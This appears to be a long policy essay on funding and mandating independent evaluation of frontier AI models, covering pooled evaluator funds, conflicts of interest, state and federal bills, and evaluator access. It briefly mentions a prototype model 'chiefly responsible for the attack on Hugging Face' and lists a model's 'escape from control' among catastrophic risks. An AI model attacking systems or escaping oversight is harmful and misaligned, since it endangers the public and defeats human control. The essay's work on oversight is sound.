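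Meta voluntarily set up a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. It put $130 million into the irrevocable trust to cover six years, or almost $22 million a year. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and ending one requires the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms, so Meta can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling. But the board can't continue without more money from Meta, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, and its members have more reason to worry about Meta's opinion as the balance runs down. A developer that set up such a trust for evaluators could reduce this problem by funding their work five years ahead, with a new payment each year. If it stopped paying after a bad report, the evaluators would have five years to find other money.

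### A compulsory fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these precedents into a scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates.

A law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance. Each developer's fee would depend on how much work its models are expected to create for evaluators, based on factors such as the number of model families, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. The law would also set rules for unpaid fees, unused balances and bankruptcies, because a developer could otherwise weaken the fund by paying late.

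A fund administrator would collect and spend the money. It would be part of the body that decides which evaluators qualify, but it would be governed separately, and neither developers nor evaluators would help run it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit it every year. The administrator would not see the evaluators' findings, so it couldn't reward or punish anyone for them.

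The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The largest would presumably fund the evaluations themselves. The second would be a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The third would provide grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators. The fourth would pay for reporting overall findings to the public, and the fifth would cover administration and appeals.

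The administrator would invite qualified evaluators to submit a plan for each evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject plans with inadequate expertise, security or staffing and compare the cost of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition judged on more than price. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't propose a replacement.

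The administrator would then pay the evaluator at agreed stages, such as when it finished collecting data or handed over evidence that others could inspect. No payment would depend on a favourable result or increase with the number of failures found. Gujarat's bonus would fit both rules, since it rewarded agreement with a second measurement, whatever the result.

Price competition fits the Gujarat evidence less well than any other part of the plan. Auditors there competed on price until some fees no longer covered the cost of taking measurements, and the experiment used a fixed fee instead. A committee that compares the cost of AI evaluations could start the same decline, because it can spot a lower price much more easily than shallower tests. It would be safer to publish a set fee for each type of evaluation and have evaluators compete on the quality of their plans.

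The plan also needs a law to create several new institutions. Lawmakers who dislike an evaluator's findings could cut the fees or replace the people who run the fund. Rumman Chowdhury, who is behind the proposal, also has a stake in it as head of Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could apply for the fund's money.

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler AI Assessment Fund that developers could start without a law. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the first members and money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to another developer after a set period.

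In both plans the fund, not the developer, chooses the evaluator. But a developer could leave the AI Assessment Fund after a bad report, or never join and still use the test methods the fund paid for. The industry would also have a say in how the fund is run. Kalkar and colleagues would limit that role to technical advice on what to ask bidders for. Capital spending is an awkward basis for the fee, because a developer that rents its chips may record most of the cost as an operating expense. A fee based on total spending on computing for training would be harder to avoid.

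### Sizing a fund and dividing the bill

Few public figures exist for the cost of a long outside assessment, so any estimate of a fund's size has to start from staffing costs. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research has agreed to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. If METR spends $35 million a year on about 50 people, each person costs around $700,000 a year, including computing and overheads. At that rate, an assessment like Apollo's would cost about $1.4 million.

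Suppose three developers release eight frontier models a year between them, and each model needs three such assessments: one of dangerous capabilities, one of behaviour and one of safeguards. If 70% of the fund pays for assessments, its size is

F = (models × assessments per model × cost per assessment) / 0.7 = (8 × 3 × $1.4 million) / 0.7 = $48 million

The assessments take $33.6 million of this. The remaining $14.4 million could go to the reserve (15% of the fund, or $7.2 million), methods and new evaluators (8%), administration (5%) and public reporting (2%). The reserve would pay for repeating about five of the 24 assessments, close to the 20% recheck rate in Gujarat.

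To divide the bill, the law could charge half of it in proportion to each developer's number of new models and half in proportion to its spending on training:

fee = F × (½ × share of models + ½ × share of training spending)

| Developer | New models | Training spending | Fee | Fee as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $24 billion | $26.4 million | 0.11% |
| B | 3 | $12 billion | $16.2 million | 0.135% |
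| C | 1 | $4 billion | $5.4 million | 0.135% |

A fee based only on the number of models would tempt developers to call a new model an update. This rule weakens that temptation. If developer C released a second model, the fund would need another $6 million, but C's fee would rise by only $3.3 million. Basing the fee only on spending would remove the temptation, but a company that released one model would then subsidise a rival that released six.

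Developer A pays 55% of the total, so the fund would run short of money within months if A refused to pay and went to court, which is the practical reason to collect fees in advance. At 0.05% of training spending, the rate in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the three developers would pay $20 million, enough for 10 assessments instead of 24 if the fund divided its money in the same way.

If every assessment cost twice as much, the fund would need $96 million, still less than 0.25% of what these developers spend on training. Finding the staff would be harder than finding the money. The 24 assessments need 48 people working full-time for a year, about as many as METR employs, and the repeats need another ten. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR is struggling to hire enough researchers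 despite the money it has raised. A fund that opened at full size might mostly raise the salaries of people who already do this work. It would do better to start with fewer assessments and spend much more than 8% on training new evaluators in its first years.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic hired an evaluator before any law or agreement had put these plans into effect. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about four times the whole fund in the example above.

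Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators, The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports.

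The two companies were already in business together. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture earns money when its clients adopt AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe would make Claude harder to recommend to them. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter stating that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the joint business group conflicts with that condition.

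Accenture does have some protection that small evaluators lack, because it has many other clients and losing Anthropic's evaluation work wouldn't threaten its survival. It can also supply more staff than any non-profit can. But Arthur Andersen also had many other clients, and the people who run an account can lose a great deal from a bad report even if the firm does not. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both may make it less inclined to favour one developer over the other, but it gives Accenture a reason to want customers to trust both.

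Kalkar and colleagues would not let an evaluator sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates. Accenture would probably have to give up one of its two roles under that rule. In the meantime, Anthropic could publish how much it pays Faculty, how long the contract lasts and on what grounds either side can end it. Anthropic could also give Faculty mainly work that another evaluator can repeat, such as attacks on safeguards, and have evaluators that sell it nothing else judge whether it keeps its commitments.

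### Refusing payment and depending on donors

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to pay for its embedded work at Anthropic itself, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic therefore has no fee to withhold. But METR depends on developers for access, and they give it substantial free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A developer that disliked a report could stop providing either.

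An unpaid evaluator may also have to negotiate over what it publishes. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money still face questions about their independence from donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that checked the oil companies. By his account, most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew on money connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. David Sacks, a former White House adviser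 on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

A more specific allegation, from the Substack writer Kevin Bass, spread in September 2026. He claimed that METR's funding traces back to Anthropic shares that came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Bass had named Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, as one of METR's supporters, but its head said the organisation had not received the shares.

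Even if the money did follow that route, putting shares in a foundation would remove the donor's private gain. But a foundation that owns part of a developer can give away more when the developer's value rises, so an evaluator that depends on its grants has a distant interest in the company doing well. That pressure is much weaker than a client's threat to cancel a contract, and nobody has shown that it changed a finding. The evaluator can limit it by publishing its donors and their holdings, which would at least let readers judge for themselves.

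Transluce publishes more about its funding than most evaluators do. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. In November 2026 it agreed to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Donations from OpenAI's staff are too small a share of its income to be much of a concern. Assessing Anthropic would be more delicate, since it might upset people who supplied nearly a third of Transluce's revenue.

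Anthropic's flotation has probably made such donors richer, so evaluators may come to depend on them more. An evaluator could cap the share of its income that comes from the employees of any one developer, perhaps at 15%. It could also keep a year's costs in reserve so that it could survive losing its largest donor. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that gives evaluators confidence they will keep their income after an unflattering report, and a reserve is the simplest way to give them that confidence without waiting for a pooled fund.

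### Shares, job offers and former employers

Personal interests are harder to see in an evaluator's accounts. The AEF-1 standard asks whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this question misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic before the flotation, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks, but disclosure doesn't stop someone from softening a finding, and a person who expects shares worth millions has a strong reason to do so.

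The scientific journal PNAS looks further back, treating interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A ban covering that period would exclude many skilled AI testers who used to work for developers. American heart specialists have a more practical rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with a relevant commercial tie, including one to a competitor, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could likewise let a developer's former employee explain how its systems work but leave the conclusions to colleagues. Job talks are easier to deal with, since the evaluator can leave the project when they begin or postpone them until the report is out.

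Direct shareholdings call for a stricter rule. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring anyone from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member own its shares directly. That rule applies to individuals, so it doesn't cover an organisation that is part-owned by a developer. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, may be such an organisation. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of four outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, a competitor of OpenAI is part-owner of a company with access to OpenAI's models in training. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar it from doing the work.

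Goodfire is also close to OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessment, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI should pay for that kind of help itself, and a pooled fund should save its money for evaluators who report to the public.

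## Laws that require evaluation

Funding independent evaluators achieves little if developers can refuse to be evaluated. Laws can remove that option, but few do. Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire outside examiners. The requirement starts in 2028, and the examiners will check whether a company follows its safety rules rather than testing its models. California and Connecticut have created ways to license evaluators but don't require developers to use them. Congress has considered stronger bills but hasn't passed any.

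### Whom to cover

Most American drafters start from computing power. Their laws and bills apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Regulators can observe computing power more easily than capability, and the two tend to rise together, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out. But algorithms improve, so developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only

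10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years, about a ninth of the threshold. A model could then escape a law whose authors had exactly that level of capability in mind.

Someone therefore needs the power to lower the threshold. Under a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, though these are mostly a reason to lower a threshold. Smaller companies would be assured that no later administration could extend the law to them by regulation, but the law may miss a growing number of dangerous models over time.

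The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law both count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting a training run into stages. Neither definition mentions the computing used for a larger model when a smaller model is trained on its answers.

Many drafters use a money threshold to decide how much a covered company has to do. Illinois reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Officials can check that figure in a company's accounts, and the rule spares small firms, but revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion and trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, but had nothing on sale, would escape the state's audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act also has a threshold for spending on AI development, but a company must exceed both limits, so the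 same laboratory would owe only the lightest duties. Anthropic's proposal would cover a company that exceeds either limit, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so it would include this laboratory. One advantage of the FRONTIER Act's definition of spending is that it includes evaluation as well as training, so a company can't avoid the limit by labeling training as evaluation.

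### What to examine, when, and what refusal should cost

A law can require tests of the model, a review of the company, or both. Rules for reviewing a company don't go out of date when a benchmark does. But an auditor who checks only compliance has to pass a company that follows weak rules. For example, if a developer's safety framework provides for outside biology tests every two years, a developer that keeps to this schedule complies even if it releases six models between tests.

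Testing before release can prevent harm to the public, but it misses models that only the developer uses, such as the prototype chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Testing on a fixed schedule can cover internal use and needn't delay a launch, but a developer can release a model the day after one assessment and wait months for the next. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued for combining testing before release with reports of what goes wrong afterwards, because no set of tests identifies every risk. A law could also set a maximum interval between assessments and require an extra one whenever a developer releases a much more capable model or starts using one widely within the company.

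A fine deters a company only if it costs more than obeying the law. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update thought high enough to hurt even the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue has since reached about $184 million a day. If, as guessed earlier, holding back a model costs 5% of revenue, waiting would cost Anthropic about $9 million a day. A company that cared only about money would therefore release the model and pay the minimum fine.

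The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by tying fines to revenue, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the year to September 2026 would be more than $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act sets a fixed maximum of $1 million per violation per day, but the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company can't treat a court order as a business expense.

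### Laws already enacted

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that requires model evaluation. Developers must evaluate any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models too. The Act recommends outside evaluators, NPR reports, but lets developers do the testing themselves.

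A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. They also agree to give evaluation teams enough staff, computing power and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. No American statute comes as close to requiring that evaluation get the same resources as training. But a developer can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance another way. OpenAI signed, but SecureBio still got only four days with Astra. The 20 days are guidance, though, and other testers may have had longer.

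Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to assess them, and takes the results into account before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far third parties took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

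These laws therefore require evaluation but largely let developers set the terms. A company has to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could comply by saying that it seldom uses them.

Illinois adds a yearly audit. Campaigners had wanted one in the California and New York laws too, but it was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit a significant change from companies reporting on their own compliance. The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audit duty begins a year later,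 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the Illinois act names no authority to approve auditors. The act also requires an audit without setting a minimum amount of testing. An auditor examining OpenAI after July 2026 could have asked whether the company followed its own rules on internal use, but would have had no duty to test any model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this requires laws that mandate evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

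Under SB 813, a California law from September 2026, organisations can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that take part get some help in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

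| Law | Does it compel evaluation? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, tests of models that pose systemic risk | The developer; signatories of the code also bring in outsiders |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Yes, under a framework the developer writes | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as above, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer, and an auditor it hires |
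| California SB 813 | No, it licenses IVOs | IVOs, if a company asks |
| California AB 1405 | No, it registers AI auditors | Auditors, if a company asks |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, it approves up to five IVOs | IVOs, if a company asks |

Licensing evaluators can be useful even if the law doesn't require developers to use them. It helps buyers and courts recognise competent evaluators, and it lets a state find out which applicants are competent before it makes companies depend on them. But the developers that most need an outside evaluation are probably the least likely to volunteer for one.

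### Bills before Congress

The three main federal designs differ most over who would do the evaluating.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on the largest | Frontier developers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Evaluator | A licensed IVO that the developer chooses | Government evaluators inside companies | The Energy Department, with outsiders where feasible |
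| Timing | A report at least every six months | Most measures start after 18 months | Before release |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties | At least $1 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act has two layers of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like Illinois's. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an IVO, which would judge whether the company's framework and precautions are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them. This would make it harder for a company to pass review by faithfully following weak rules. The IVO would also cover risks from internal use.

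To get a licence, an evaluator would give a new under secretary of commerce a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary could license it only after finding the plan adequate and the evaluator independent of the AI industry. The evaluator would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. In that last case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act. This exception would give evaluators a reason to document the problems they find.

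Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, likes the bill because it lets competing evaluators improve their testing methods instead of fixing one method in law. But the Foundation for American Innovation explains that developers would choose their evaluators, so the threat of losing a licence would have to outweigh an evaluator's wish to keep a client. Gujarat's old rules relied on the same threat and failed.

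The bill's standard is also looser than it sounds, because it accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause $1 trillion in damage. An IVO that put the chance of that damage at 5% would pass the model, because the expected damage would be $50 billion (0.05 × $1 trillion). An IVO that put the chance at 15% would fail it, and nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to show which IVO is right.

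Evaluation under the bill would start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence, developers would have a year to retain an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and that licence came on the day the rules were due, the first report might not arrive until February 2029.

Three House members, including the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would see models long before release and would not have to please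 a client. But the government would have to recruit them on public salaries, and they could face political pressure like that on CAISI in 2026.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the strictest about timing, because developers could not release a covered model, even as a free download, unless they took part in the Energy Department's evaluation programme. They would have to give the department code, training data and model weights on request. The bill does not require a model to pass, so a developer that took part could release a model even if it did very badly. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

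The effectiveness of a testing duty of this kind depends on the agency that carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could test two models at a time, with 30 days for each, and four developers submitted models in the same week, two of the models would reach the public without a completed test. A law with such a deadline needs a budget that grows with the number of releases, or agencies will miss deadlines at the busiest times.

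None of these bills is close to a final vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible floor vote in December. Bills not passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. States may move faster, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Outside auditing may still have better prospects than most ideas. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named it among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates support.

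### The executive order and the White House accord

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In March 2026 it told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The June executive order then asked developers for early access to their models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers.

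In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord left room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

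The accord covers more of the industry than any single evaluation contract, and the companies agreed to it in far less time than Congress takes to pass a law. It changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already announced plans to expand their work with outside evaluators, but it could matter more for companies that hadn't. However, a company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces embarrassment but no fine or court order, and the pressure to keep the pledge will be weakest when a rival is about to release a better model.

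### Cost, delay and competition with China

The direct cost of these laws is small. At the earlier estimate of $1.4 million per assessment, two IVO reports a year would cost a developer $2.8 million. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the reports would cost less than 0.1% of that. In statements published by Capitol Releases, supporters say the bill would affect only a handful of companies.

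Delay costs far more, but only some legal requirements cause it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could require a developer to wait before releasing a model, but Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports do not.

Having no statute doesn't guarantee speed either. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI argues that officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with legal powers not designed for AI, leaving the company without due process. The administration lifted the controls around the end of June. Routine evaluation under known rules might have found the problem earlier, and Anthropic would at least have known what to expect.

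Opponents also worry that American companies will slow down while Chinese ones don't. This is a serious objection to a long or open-ended test before every release, but a much weaker one to a review that runs alongside development or a test with a firm deadline. In July 2026, the best American models got much further through AISI's simulated attack than Kimi K3 did, so American developers had some room for a short delay. The House and Senate bills would also formally cover a Chinese company that offered a frontier model in the United States. But fines are hard to collect abroad, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

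### Conflicting state rules and federal override

Many who raise the China argument are really objecting to a patchwork of state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, used that objection in June to argue for the Great American AI Act, the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes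 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

State requirements for evaluation differ much less than those counts suggest. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, so a company can write one framework for all three. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law whose audit and reporting rules were at least as strict as its own.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a negotiating draft in the Senate would also have overridden state AI laws.

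Illinois would lose little in the short run, because the federal bill copies much of the state's audit requirement. But states could no longer go further if the federal rules proved weak or the administration didn't enforce them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, his group also criticises the act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Opposition to the three-year freeze is bipartisan. The 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against it include Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier bill died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

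On 19 November, Trahan revised her outline to make the federal law a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive, though she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The SAFE AI Act would also allow more protective state laws. A floor keeps the backstop, but companies would still face more than one set of rules, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, it is unclear whether requiring a test of each new model, but no review of the company, is stronger or weaker than requiring a review of the company every six months. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying that states may always add tests, audits or reports.

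### Too few evaluators

If a mandate takes effect before there are enough competent evaluators, it will produce superficial reports. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half from the law's signing to prepare. The FRONTIER Act delays the IVO requirement until a licensed evaluator can take on a client, and it lets IVOs subcontract specialised work.

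The staffing needs look manageable if the law stays narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. Assessing each developer twice a year would mean ten assessments, and if each assessment took two person-years, as Apollo's work at OpenAI is expected to, the country would need 20 full-time evaluators. That is fewer than METR employs, though METR's staff already have other work, and the yearly audits would need more people. At this scale, the institute suggests, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could. CAISI's budget and its treatment in 2026 are reasons to doubt this. But licensing several competing firms makes more sense for 50 developers than for five, especially if the firms would all hire from the same small group of people.

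### Catastrophic and everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues' main complaint is that a narrow law leaves most harm from AI outside its scope. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from control. If employers used a model to screen job applicants and it wrongly rejected 100,000 people who each lost $5,000 in wages, the total loss would be $500 million, but these laws would not require any evaluator to look for the fault. The same would be true if the loss were $50 billion, because the harm would come from many small decisions rather than a single incident.

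Kalkar and colleagues also expect these laws to affect which skills evaluators develop. If the steady work is testing frontier models for weapons knowledge, the field will become good at that but remain poor at helping a hospital or an employer. Such organisations need evidence about their particular use of a model, since the same model may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. In one survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

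The best argument for putting catastrophes first is that nobody can reverse them, whereas courts and regulators can at least compensate a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool. The few people able to test for catastrophic risks also can't check every hiring tool. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the companies that deploy and use AI, but states don't always do so. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, which, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, removed many safety and testing requirements. Congress could instead broaden federal evaluation to cover serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose. Nuclear and computing experts at the Energy Department would then have to judge questions that civil rights and competition agencies understand better.

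Separate laws for high-risk uses seem better, and Kalkar and colleagues themselves don't want independent verification for every AI tool. A frontier law could still help by requiring developers to share technical information with evaluators of products built on their models. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside software company, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not supply complete and credible information in time, which hampered later audits.

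## Access, time and the right to publish

Even when a law requires an evaluation and a fund pays for it, the developer still controls what the evaluator sees. Evaluators need the developer's agreement to read the records of a training run, talk frankly with the engineer who built the monitoring system, or publish their findings. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised some outsiders access like an employee's, then spent weeks negotiating with evaluators over what that meant.

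### What an evaluator has to see

Evaluators can query a model before release to find out what customers will soon be able to do with it. They also need a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities. Checkpoints, the copies a developer saves at intervals during training, help show when a behaviour first appeared. Monitoring alerts and incident reports contain evidence of how a model behaves when the company's own staff use it, which an outside test can't reproduce. Interviews with employees help evaluators work out which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

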